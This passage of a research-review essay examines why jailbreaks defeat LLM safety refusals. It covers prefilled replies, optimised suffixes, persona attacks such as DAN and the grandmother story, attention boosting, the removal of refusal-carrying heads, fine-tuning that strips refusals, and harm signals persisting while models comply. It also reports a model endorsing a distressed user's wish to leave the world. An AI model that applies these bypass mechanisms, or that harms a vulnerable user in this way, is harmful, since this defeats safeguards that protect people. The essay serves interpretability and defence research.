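Real models seem to have learned much of this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model's next-token probabilities with those of its base version at every point in a set of harmful answers. The two differed much more over the first few tokens than later. The safety-trained Llama produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when the researchers began its reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they began it with 40.

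The training methods help explain why safety training changes later tokens so little. People who write example replies don't usually start giving bomb instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals rarely produces a harmful beginning, so the grader has few chances to penalise what follows one.

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on 256 examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal partway through. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. The success rate of five-token openings fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of optimised suffixes on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

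A more recent method, in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), also extends the effect of safety training further into the reply. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. Shallowness therefore seems to result from particular training methods. Developers can change these methods, so findings from 2024 may not describe current models.

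If refusals are shallow, meaning that they depend mainly on the first few words of a reply, a framing such as a sad story should matter mainly by changing those words. Once two replies share the same opening, the story should make little further difference. If objectives compete instead, the story could keep favouring compliance throughout the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that optimised suffixes do more than secure an agreeing opening, which counts against a purely shallow account of those attacks.

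The two accounts also overlap most on forced openings. Wei and colleagues classify these attacks as cases of competing objectives, while Qi and colleagues say they work by getting past the first few tokens, where safety training has most of its effect. In both accounts, the reply keeps going because the model tends to continue the text it has started. They differ on how much safety signal remains after the opening to oppose that tendency.

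### Replies begun for the model

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, began the replies of four small open models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) with a short phrase of agreement. Without the phrase, three of the models refused almost every plain harmful request and the fourth refused 63%. With it, refusals fell to between 0% and 5%, and refusal no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better than chance.

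A probe trained to recognise harmful requests still gave high scores to the requests that the models granted with the phrase, averaging 0.91 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means harmful. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the most detailed comparison, these requests scored 0.975, and those it had refused without the phrase scored 0.966.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the probe read the last token of the prompt and, as Kwon points out, a later phrase couldn't change that reading. But it does show that a strong signal of harm at the end of the prompt isn't enough to produce a refusal once the reply has started in another direction.

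The harm signal still had some influence. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and it tended to refuse those with higher probe scores. The score separated refused from granted requests with an accuracy measure of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This evidence is modest, but it fits competition better than the idea that nothing counteracts compliance after the opening.

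Kwon next added the direction associated with harm to the model's internal states during the reply, across the supplied phrase and the 18 tokens after it. Adding it to the first half of this span restored refusal in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it to the second half restored refusal in only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at a single opening position restored it in 9%. The outcome therefore depended on the supplied phrase and roughly the next seven tokens, so the effect was shallow but not limited to a single token.

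In another test, cutting attention from the early reply to the supplied phrase raised refusals from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was cut. Kwon then made the same cut in the base model, which has no safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while the matched cut left it at 64%. The phrase therefore works mostly through ordinary text continuation and doesn't need to switch off a safety mechanism. Safety training still had an effect, since cutting attention to the phrase shifted about eight times as much probability towards refusal words in the chat model as in the base model.

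These were small models, and the effect was weaker in the larger ones that Kwon checked. The phrase reduced refusals from 98% to 24% at 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% at 14 billion. These figures are weak evidence about current commercial models, which are much larger and have had far more safety training.

A grandmother story also doesn't supply the reply's first words. It can only make an affectionate opening more likely, and a harmless opening may not be enough. When Kwon began the reply as if introducing a poem, the model almost never refused, but it never produced harmful instructions either, whereas it produced them 47% of the time after the agreeing phrase. A term of endearment might get the model past the point where it would normally refuse, but the story would still have to lead it from there to the recipe.

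A model's internal states still contain information about harm deep into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through a reply. Internal states at those tokens separated harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly the further the reply had gone, and much more clearly than states at the reply's latest words. It may matter that these tokens mark the assistant as the speaker.

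### When another character answers

A base model can continue dialogue spoken by a pirate, a nurse or a con artist. Later training teaches it to speak as one character, a helpful assistant who declines some requests. On the persona account, role-play or an emotional conversation can move the model towards another character, who may lack the assistant's habit of refusing.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles and recorded its internal states. They subtracted the average state across the roles from the average state when the model answered as itself, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The consultant and reviewer roles lie near the assistant's end, and the ghost and bard roles lie towards the other.

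To test whether the direction affects safety, the researchers used 1,100 prompts that assign the model a character likely to help with something harmful. These prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions without a character. Pushing the models' internal states towards the assistant substantially reduced the harmful answers. The models mostly engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so the direction does more than trigger refusals.

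A milder intervention, activation capping, acts only when the model strays too far. Let p be the state's position along the axis and τ the lowest position allowed. Then, if p is below τ,

new state = old state + (τ − p) × assistant direction

and otherwise the state stays as it was. In the two models tested, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four standard tests of ability.

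Lu and colleagues also found that models can drift without being told to play a role. They had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to the assistant's end when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Confessions of emotional vulnerability were among the messages that led to the most drift. The model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message, so a single sad message could in principle move it.

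A separate test linked position to harmful compliance. The researchers combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further a model was from the assistant's end after the opening turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer on the next. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Openings near the assistant's end very rarely led to harmful answers. The angel and the demon were about equally far from that end, but the demon complied more, so moving away from it makes harmful behaviour possible but not inevitable.

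Those opening turns used assigned roles, not grief. The evidence that emotional drift leads to harmful responses comes from individual conversations, such as one in which Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. That is a serious failure to protect someone, but it differs from giving dangerous instructions that the model would normally withhold. Each step from sadness to drift to harmful compliance has some support, but these experiments don't test the whole sequence by ending with a dangerous request. Miao and colleagues came closer to directly testing whether sadness leads to harmful compliance, and found none from Llama-3.1-8B after a statement of feeling.

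If the persona account is right, two roles with equally demanding instructions should produce different rates of compliance when one character would help with a crime and the other would not. The competing-objectives account gives no obvious reason for a difference, because both roles call for the same amount of obedience. The angel and demon example supports the persona account. The grandmother example is harder for that account to explain, because a loving grandmother is unlikely to recite instructions for napalm. The user's story has to give her that habit, much as Sid's did when it had her read out Windows keys at bedtime.

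Some jailbreaks involve personas much more than others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal feature that, when strengthened, makes a model talk like a comically evil character. The feature's activity separated persona jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Claiming to be doing historical research can also get a model to answer, but that approach relies less on this feature.

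*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model fine-tuned to have an evil character. Successful persona-based jailbreaks strongly activated a direction associated with evil, while failed direct requests did not. The two groups differ in both the kind of prompt and the outcome, so the comparison can't show that the activation caused the jailbreaks to succeed.

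When Chowdhury and colleagues added a persona to a role-play prompt that already had a scenario and closing instructions, harmful compliance rose by only 12.4 percentage points, about a third of what the scenario had contributed. This may be only weak evidence against the persona account, because all their prompts had professional settings, and Lu and colleagues found that analyst and researcher personas are already close to the assistant. A persona less like the assistant, such as a dead grandmother, might move the model further.

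Experiments in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) suggest that a persona can compete with refusal instead of replacing it. A prompt assigning an evil persona produced no compliance with harmful requests by itself. When the researchers also pushed the model's internal state along a direction that strengthens whichever persona is active, compliance rose to 95%. The same push produced 45% compliance under the normal assistant persona, so the evil persona clearly mattered but cannot be the whole explanation.

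*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which covers transformers and models built on other designs, reports that 38.0% of role-play attacks still succeeded when refusal was strengthened, 79.5% when only the persona was suppressed, and 17.5% when both were done. If the persona had replaced one that refuses, suppressing it should have restored most refusals. An intervention could also make the model begin with a refusal, but the rest of the reply then returned to the harmful answer under the persona's influence. This is hard to reconcile with a purely shallow account, and it resembles the conflict that the persona account was supposed to make unnecessary.

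The persona and training-gap accounts overlap in languages with little text on the web, where safety refusals tend to be weaker. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The less web text a language had, the further the model's default state tended to be from the assistant end of the English axis (rank correlation 0.83). In nine languages, the model clearly gave harmful help in response to a persona jailbreak 51.1% of the time. Pushing the model towards the assistant reduced this to 22.9%, and pushing it away raised it to 57.7%.

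Refusals may be unreliable in a language such as Swahili because the assistant character is weak in that language, or too little training in Swahili may have weakened both. Yoo and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the training data. Researchers could add Swahili safety examples and check whether the default state moves towards the assistant as refusals improve. If refusals recovered but the state didn't move, the lack of safety examples would be the better explanation.

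## Does changing attention change the answer?

The explanations predict different results if we change how a model distributes its attention without changing the prompt. If a story works by drawing attention away from the request, returning that attention should restore the refusal. If the safety signal is intact but something else outweighs it, a normal amount of attention to the request won't be enough to restore the refusal, though an unusually large amount might be. And if safety training never covered this kind of request, or the model has adopted another character, the model could pay plenty of attention to the request and still not refuse.

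Anyone with an open model can test this by using software to alter the attention scores while the model runs. The results are harder to interpret than they look, for reasons that came up in a debate about older models.

### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common assumption that the words with the most attention are responsible for a model's output. Their main models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and carries information along. These networks read each text in both directions. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the states at all the words, and the model used that average to make its prediction. The tasks included judging movie reviews, detecting diabetes in hospital records and answering questions about news articles.

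The assumption implies that attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should give different predictions. Jain and Wallace found that neither was consistently true. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and how sensitive the prediction was to that word was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Other measures of importance also have flaws, but the two that Jain and Wallace used agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

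In one negative review, the model gave a high attention weight to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that favoured "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved that prediction by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that the test allowed too much freedom. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for one text at a time and kept the rest of the model fixed. A real model computes its weights for every text with the same learned parameters, so it might never produce the weights that worked for one text. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models, also recurrent, to make the same predictions with different attention weights. Where this succeeded, the new weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler classifier.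 The original weights therefore held information about the task, even if other weights could support the same prediction.

Jain and Wallace's own comparison suggests that shuffling did so little because the recurrent network had already mixed the words together before attention was applied. In a simpler model with no recurrent network, the correlation on movie reviews was about 0.65. With a recurrent network, the state at "was" may contain much of the model's information about "waste", so it hardly matters which of the two gets the weight.

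That part carries over to transformers. After a few layers, the state at each token contains information from earlier tokens, so a head that attends strongly to "grandmother" isn't necessarily retrieving information about a grandmother. But the recurrent models could also move information between words without attention, so they could work even when attention was poorly placed. A transformer can move information between words only through attention, which is why the knockouts by Ben-Tov and colleagues could make nearly all of their jailbreaks fail. So attention weights in a transformer can be a poor guide to which word mattered, even though the answer depends on attention.

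### When more attention to a rule weakens it

As the three-token example showed, a head's effect depends on the content it reads as well as on its attention weights:

push towards refusal = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + …

Here aᵢ is the attention weight on token i, and pᵢ measures how far that token's transformed content points along the refusal direction. In an example with invented numbers, a prompt has only two tokens, a rule and a request, and three heads each give 80% of their attention to the rule and 20% to the request. Someone then raises the rule's share to 97%.

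| Head | Content from the rule | Content from the request | Push with 80% on the rule | Push with 97% on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing | 3 | 2 | 2.80 | 2.97 |
| Indifferent | 0.05 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Suppressing | −1 | 2 | −0.40 | −0.91 |

In the indifferent head, the rule gets 80% of the attention but contributes only 0.04 of the total push of 0.44 toward refusal, because its transformed content is close to zero. Giving the rule more attention makes a refusal less likely, because it takes attention away from the request, which supplies nearly all of the push. In the suppressing head, more attention to the rule weakens the refusal directly.

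The arithmetic allows a suppressing head, which attends to a rule and cancels its effect. Training could produce one because it rewards only the final output, so one head could learn to correct for another whose effect is too strong. Real heads can at least do something similar with other text. Yin and colleagues found that attack text contributed negatively to refusal in some heads.

All three heads would produce the same map of attention weights, so we can't use the map to determine which of them a model has. We can determine this by changing the weights, because the direction in which the model's answer moves should depend on the head.

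### Turning up the attention on an instruction

Several methods raise a model's attention to an instruction while it writes, without retraining it. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, introduced one called InstABoost, which adds a constant B to the attention score of every instruction token before the softmax. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, this multiplies the odds of attending to the instruction by e^B. If the instruction's share was s, then

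new share = s × e^B / (s × e^B + 1 − s)

With B = 2, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4. An instruction that had 20% of the attention had odds of 1 to 4. Those odds become 7.4 to 4, which is a share of about 65%.

PASTA, an earlier method, lowers the attention scores of everything except the instruction, but only in heads chosen by a preliminary search. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) presents SpotLight, which sets a target for the instruction's share of attention. If the share is already above the target, SpotLight does nothing. Otherwise it adds log(target / current share) to the instruction's scores, which brings the share close to the target. The formulas give quite different results for a head that already attends to the instruction and one that hardly does.

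| Method | Change to the scores | A 20% share becomes | A 2% share becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Subtracts 4.6 from all other tokens, in selected heads | 96% | 67% |
| SpotLight | Raises the instruction towards a target of 10%, in all heads | 20% | 9% |
| InstABoost | Adds 2 to the instruction, in all heads | 65% | 13% |

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on IFEval, a set of prompts with easily checked instructions, such as a minimum length. On average, the models followed every instruction in 43% of the prompts with neither method, 51% with SpotLight, and 44% with PASTA. The largest models also improved, and Llama 3.1 70B went from 45% to 54%.

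Boosting also slowed the decline in instruction-following over longer conversations. Over five turns, accuracy fell by 18.2% on average without SpotLight and by 9.3% with it. However, repeating the instructions at every turn cut the loss from about 20% to about 5% in the models Venkateswaran and Contractor used for that comparison. A developer can do that without access to the model's attention scores.

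Guardieiro and colleagues tested InstABoost on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B. It raised success at expressing a requested emotion from 69% to 88%, and at adopting a requested motive, such as seeking wealth, from 86% to 93%. It made no difference on general factual questions. Success at avoiding toxic text went from 64% to 62%, a change well within the margin of error.

These gains are good evidence that attention to an instruction can affect whether a model follows it. But emphasis seems to help with whatever part of a prompt a task depends on, not just instructions. When Venkateswaran and Contractor used SpotLight to emphasise the relevant facts in a question-answering task, accuracy improved by about 10% on average.

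Guardieiro and colleagues explain the effect with an idealised model in which the instruction and the rest of the prompt each supply rules, and attention decides how much each rule counts. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at a given step, a boost of B increases the push that the competing text needs to override the instruction by roughly

(m × e^B + k) / (m + k)

With B = 2, the competing text has to push 4.2 times as hard when there is one rule on each side, but only 1.3 times as hard when one instruction rule faces 19 others. The same boost therefore protects a rule much less in a crowded prompt. In this model, the prompt's contents compete and attention affects how hard the competing text has to push, so the objective-conflict and attention accounts could both be partly right.

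### Boosting and refusals

Venkateswaran and Contractor also tested refusals, using a system prompt that listed harmful topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to requests about them. They sent 2,000 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak set, along with 210 harmless ones that looked suspicious. When they applied SpotLight to the written instruction, refusals of any kind rose by an average of 6.2%, and refusals in the exact words of the instruction rose by 9.7%.

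A refusal that uses the exact phrase almost certainly came from the prompt, while one worded differently could have come from the models' training. In Llama 3.1 8B, exact refusals rose by 28.3% and refusals overall by only 9.4%, which suggests that the extra attention changed how the model refused more than whether it refused.

As the target share of attention increased, the models refused more harmful requests but also noticeably more harmless ones. PASTA, which uses a much stronger fixed bias, made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmless request in the set. The boost therefore looks more like a general push towards refusal. If inattention to the rule were the only fault, restoring attention should fix the failures without changing correct answers.

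Strong boosts can also make a model ignore the user. Guardieiro and colleagues asked a model to define art and to sound sad. With a high SpotLight target, it described its sadness and did not define art. InstABoost degraded less as its strength increased, but the same team had designed it, and Venkateswaran and Contractor also got the best results from their own method.

Guardieiro and colleagues ran a safety test in the opposite direction, adding an instruction to answer harmful requests and boosting attention to it. Without the boost, Llama 3 8B answered none of the requests. With InstABoost, it gave harmful answers 59% of the time, compared with about 3% with SpotLight and 0% with PASTA.

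This comes close to what the attention account describes, because the prompt's wording stayed the same and a safety refusal failed when attention moved to other text. But giving the instruction a larger share of attention automatically leaves a smaller share for the request, so the test can't show whether the refusal failed because the model registered less of the request or because the instruction had a stronger effect. For comparison, Guardieiro and colleagues also pushed the model's internal states in a random direction, and this produced harmful answers 83% of the time. Refusals in this model evidently break under disturbances that aren't specific to attention, so breaking them with an attention boost is weaker evidence for the attention account than it seems.

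A written safety instruction can also gain influence without anyone adjusting attention scores. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, measured influence by comparing the state that enters a feed-forward layer at the last token with and without the instruction:

influence = (state with · state without) / (state without · state without)

A value of 1 is supposed to mean that the instruction had no effect. Dherin and colleagues then modified the instruction, for instance by adding an ending found by automated search, to raise this value on harmful requests and keep it near 1 on harmless ones. In Gemma 3 1B, the original one-sentence instruction cut the success rate of harmful requests from 26.5% to 13.8% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 11.6% to 19.6%. They could trade one kind of error for the other by changing how heavily they penalised influence on harmless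 requests, and some settings reduced both kinds.

The influence score can miss a large change in the model's state. If the state is (1, 0) without the instruction and (1, 3) with it, the score is still 1. Dherin and colleagues report that the two states stay closely aligned in practice, which would make such cases rare. Their results suggest that controlling a rule's influence can be useful in itself, whatever share of attention the rule receives.

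### Moving attention to words that say little

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya used almost the same technique as InstABoost, but applied it to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They added a bias to these tokens in all heads and layers. They hypothesized that these tokens pass context along through a sentence, so more attention to them should help a model use earlier text.

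They first checked that attention had moved. With a bias of 2, the average attention weight on these tokens at a distance of five tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in one model and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in another, relative increases of 16% and 24%.

| Model | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No significant improvement |
| OPT 1.3B | Small gains at short distances, small losses at long ones, roughly zero overall |
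| Llama 3.2 3B | Worse by up to 5 percentage points, but in only two runs |

Dangal and Shakya's evidence is too thin to fully support their conclusion that average attention mostly describes a computation rather than controlling it. They confirmed the attention shift only at a distance of five tokens, but the most important null results are at 40 to 90 tokens, where the bias may have had less effect. The shift was also mild, given that the same bias would raise a 20% share of attention to 65% under the boosting formula. A single head would show a rise this small if the boosted tokens already held about 80% of its attention and were competing mainly with one another.

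Dangal and Shakya also compared how quickly attention fades with distance and how well each model retrieves a fact. OPT 1.3B found the right name 84.0% of the time at 80 tokens, and Llama 3.2 1B found it 58.5% of the time. Attention fades faster in Llama, so this is the result one would expect if attention mattered, although Dangal and Shakya say it runs against what the attention curves predict. Better evidence for their view is that both models retrieved facts more accurately at longer distances, where average attention was lower, but the spacing between the facts changed too.

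All of these were base models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and none of the tests involved an instruction or a refusal, so the results are compatible with those for SpotLight and InstABoost. Extra attention to a token can help only if the token's state contains useful information that the model wasn't already using, and a preposition's state may contain little such information.

Another of their experiments may be more relevant to stories because it added tokens to the text. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries did less damage to predictions than inserting random words, and in the 3-billion-parameter Llama it improved the ranking of the correct word. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a new token gives the model another place to compute something from the context, whereas boosting only makes it reuse states it has already computed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the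 commas, because the random words also went in random places. Still, a bereavement story adds hundreds of new states to a prompt, and an explanation based only on how attention moves among existing tokens would miss what those states contribute.

### A few heads carry much of the safety effect

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, looked for the heads that matter most to refusals in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each of 50 harmful prompts, they measured how strongly every head's output lined up with the refusal direction, ranked the heads, and removed the output of the highest-ranked ones.

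Removing even a moderate number of attention heads sharply increased harmful answers. For example, with 50 of its 1,024 heads (about 5%) removed, Llama 3 8B gave a detailed answer to a request it had previously refused. Many of the same heads ranked near the top for different prompts, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Several kinds of jailbreak also reduced the combined score of the top eight heads in Llama 2.

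The ranking uses the size of a head's output along the refusal direction and ignores the sign, so a head that pushes strongly against refusal would rank as high as one that pushes for it. Removing many heads also damages the model in other ways. Qwen 7B replied that it did not understand the request in 4% of cases after 100 heads were removed, and in 46% after 200 were removed.

Still, Venkateswaran and Contractor found a different pattern for ordinary instructions. Boosting attention in one head of one layer often made instruction following worse than no boost, and boosting every head in every layer worked best. A model may process requests about format or length throughout its layers but depend on a much smaller set of heads to refuse. The two studies used different methods, so this is only a possibility. If it's right, a method that improves obedience to written instructions won't necessarily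 affect the heads needed for a safety refusal.

Training can apparently change this concentration. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the four models to refuse while randomly switching off half the heads at each step, so that refusal could not depend on a small group of heads. Harmful answers then increased more slowly as they removed heads. The success rate of one attack fell from 100% to about 1% on Llama 3 8B and from 100% to 21% on Qwen2 7B, and the models refused harmless requests about as often as before. However, they report comparisons with the original models, so some of the improvement may come from extra safety training rather than from switching off heads.

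When a head that is necessary for refusal fails, a change in its attention weights may not be the cause. Removing a head, like swapping heads in the role-play experiments, changes both its weights and the content it reads. Suppose that on a plain request a head gives the word "napalm" a weight of 0.5 and reads refusal content of 4 from it, for a push toward refusal of 2. Inside a story, the weight is 0.4 and the content is 1, so the push is 0.4. Restoring the old weight raises the push only to 0.5, while restoring the old content raises it to 1.6. Most of the loss therefore came from the change in content, although someone who looked only at the weights could plausibly blame the drop in attention.

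A story placed before the request can alter the model's state at the word "napalm", while a suffix can't because it comes after the word. By the time the head reads that state, earlier layers may have made it represent something more like "napalm, in the bedtime speech of a fictional grandmother". The same uncertainty applies to the safety and continuation heads of Deng and colleagues, who also changed the heads' whole outputs.

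### Symptom, route or root cause

Attention can be involved in a failed refusal to different degrees, which the popular explanation usually overlooks. The shift in attention weights when a model complies may be only a symptom that does nothing to cause the compliance. The heads might reflect a decision that earlier layers have largely settled. Hu and colleagues measured low attention rates during jailbreaks, but that correlation can't rule out this possibility.

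The framing may affect the answer through attention. The knockout results come close to establishing this for optimised suffixes, and it is likely for any story too. But this explains little about why the refusal failed, because the suffix would act through attention whether it suppressed the request, added a push towards compliance or activated another character.

The strongest claim is that misallocated attention is the root cause of the override. For this to be true, the heads that contribute to refusal must attend less to the relevant text during an override than when the model refuses, and that drop alone must be enough to change the answer. The boosting studies don't establish this, because increasing attention could correct the answer even if low attention didn't cause the override.

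Suppose a written rule gets 20% of a head's attention, both in a plain prompt and in one with a story. The rule's content is worth 5, so it pushes towards refusal by 1. The story adds an opposing push of 1.5 through other heads, so the model complies. Adding 2 to the rule's attention score raises its share to 65% and its push to 3.2, and the model refuses again. The extra attention restores the refusal even though the story never reduced the rule's share, and the model had complied only because the opposing push was stronger.

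A fair test would therefore restore attention only to its level in the plain prompt. Researchers could record the attention weights of the refusal-related heads on a plain request, then impose them on the matching tokens in the version with a story, without changing the content at any token. For a safety refusal, those tokens are the words of the request. If the refusal returns and the model still tells harmless bedtime stories, the result would strongly support the attention account. If the refusal returns only when researchers also restore the content, the story has changed the information that reaches those heads, and the attention weights were at most a small part of the problem.

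## Does the model still recognise the harm when it complies?

A story could stop a model from refusing by hiding the harm, so that the model treats a request for napalm much like a request for soap. Or the model might recognise the harm and comply anyway, because something fails between recognition and refusal. Teaching a model to spot danger inside bedtime stories would help with the first failure but do little about the second.

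Helpfulness can override safety only if the model recognises that a request is harmful and this recognition pushes it towards refusal. A model that mistakes a dangerous request for a harmless one isn't overriding anything, and a model might also recognise harm without any push towards refusal. Researchers therefore need to measure recognition and the push towards refusal separately, though for some time many treated them as one.

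### One direction with two possible meanings

The refusal direction r shows how easy it is to confuse them. Arditi and colleagues computed it in 2024 by subtracting average states on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones, at the template tokens after the instruction. To remove it, they scaled r to a length of 1 and subtracted whatever part of a state lay along it:

new state = old state − (old state · r) × r

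If r is (1, 0), for example, the edit changes a state of (3, 4) to (0, 4) and leaves everything at right angles to r the same. It became a standard tool. A single direction now looks like a simplification, since later work that Chowdhury and colleagues cite found several independent directions.

But chat models refuse most harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones, so the subtraction doesn't show whether r represents "this request is harmful" or "a refusal comes next". When a jailbreak weakens the signal along r, the model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so without going on to refuse.

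### Separating harm from refusal

The two meanings come apart when a model makes a mistake. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused because they sounded dangerous. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. At two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the answer-start position, they scored each state as

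score = similarity to refused harmful requests − similarity to answered harmless requests

At the end of the instruction, the model's internal representations of requests it handled wrongly grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that it went on to answer still resembled, on average, the harmful requests it refused. At the position where the answer starts, the grouping reversed, and the same requests resembled harmless ones that the model answered.

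Only a few template tokens separate the two positions, but when Zhao and colleagues left them out, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2. The unfamiliar format may explain part of the drop. Still, the result suggests that refusal forms partly after the model has processed the whole request.

The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, in the same way as the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity of about 0.1). Adding either one to harmless instructions could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

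Both directions can cause refusals, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They placed each instruction inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. With harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

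This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request. If it only favoured words of refusal, it would have favoured "No" here. The evidence about the refusal direction is less clear, because "No" is a word of refusal. Adding the refusal direction might have made the instruction seem more harmful while also pushing the model towards "No", which would have hidden the first effect.

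### What survives different jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness score as a detector, which flags a prompt when its score, averaged over all layers, is above zero. They ran it on harmful prompts that each model had failed to refuse, so the detection rate is the share of these prompts that the model still represented internally as more harmful than harmless.

| Prompts that the model answered | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
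|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Hand-built jailbreak templates | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewrites | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Plain harmful requests | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

Optimised suffixes almost never hid the harm from the model, so they must have interfered with how it responded to the harm. But in a quarter to more than half of successful persuasion attacks, depending on the model, its internal state leaned towards treating the request as harmless.

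That could mean persuasion deceives the model. But these prompts came from the method of Zeng and colleagues, which rewrites the whole message and sometimes makes the request milder. When it does, a model that rates the request as less harmful is partly right. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text, caught at most 17.8% of the same persuasive prompts, which could be because the prompts deceived it too or because the requests were milder.

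In the last row, Llama 3 and Qwen2 registered harm in only a little over half of the plain requests that they wrongly answered, so a model can fail to register harm even without any framing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off at zero is somewhat arbitrary, and moving it would change all these percentages.

They also fine-tuned the models to stop refusing, using 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score of those requests hardly changed. Training can evidently remove most of a model's refusals while leaving its recognition of harm in place.

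### Attacks that suppress different signals

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B under three jailbreaks. DAN prompts the model to adopt a persona without restrictions, PAIR rewrites the request until it works, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. The directions came from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The table shows Llama's signals before the reply began, for successful attacks only.

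| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR (rewriting) | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack (code) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

DAN is the closest of the three to the grandmother prompt, since both give the model a character to play. Its pattern is also the clearest case of the model recognising harm but failing to refuse. CodeAttack fits the training-gap account better, because the model responded to the disguised request much as it did to a harmless one.

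Chua and colleagues' measurements show that PAIR succeeds while the refusal direction is active, which is an exception to their summary that successful attacks suppress it. If the direction does represent refusal here, something outweighed the model's tendency to refuse, as the objective-conflict account would predict. It's equally possible that the direction, which was computed from plain requests, represents something else in a heavily rewritten one.

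The DAN case doesn't rule out a contest either. The weak refusal signal at the answer-start position might be one side of the contest, in which case that side had nearly vanished. Or earlier layers might have already settled a contest between recognised harm and the persona's demands, and the weak signal is the result.

Chua and colleagues then examined the reply itself, using directions computed from its first 32 tokens. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong again while the model was writing the harmful answer. Under CodeAttack, they recovered less. The researchers conclude that the model recognises what it is writing, but too late to change its answer. Their method somewhat favours that conclusion, because they plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked. They also defined the harm direction in replies by comparing harmful text with harmless text, so harmful text would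 score highly on it almost by definition.

If jailbreaks exploit a gap between the two signals, closing the gap should help. HARC is a fine-tuning method that tries to do this. For a harmful prompt, it adds a penalty whenever either signal is below a target m:

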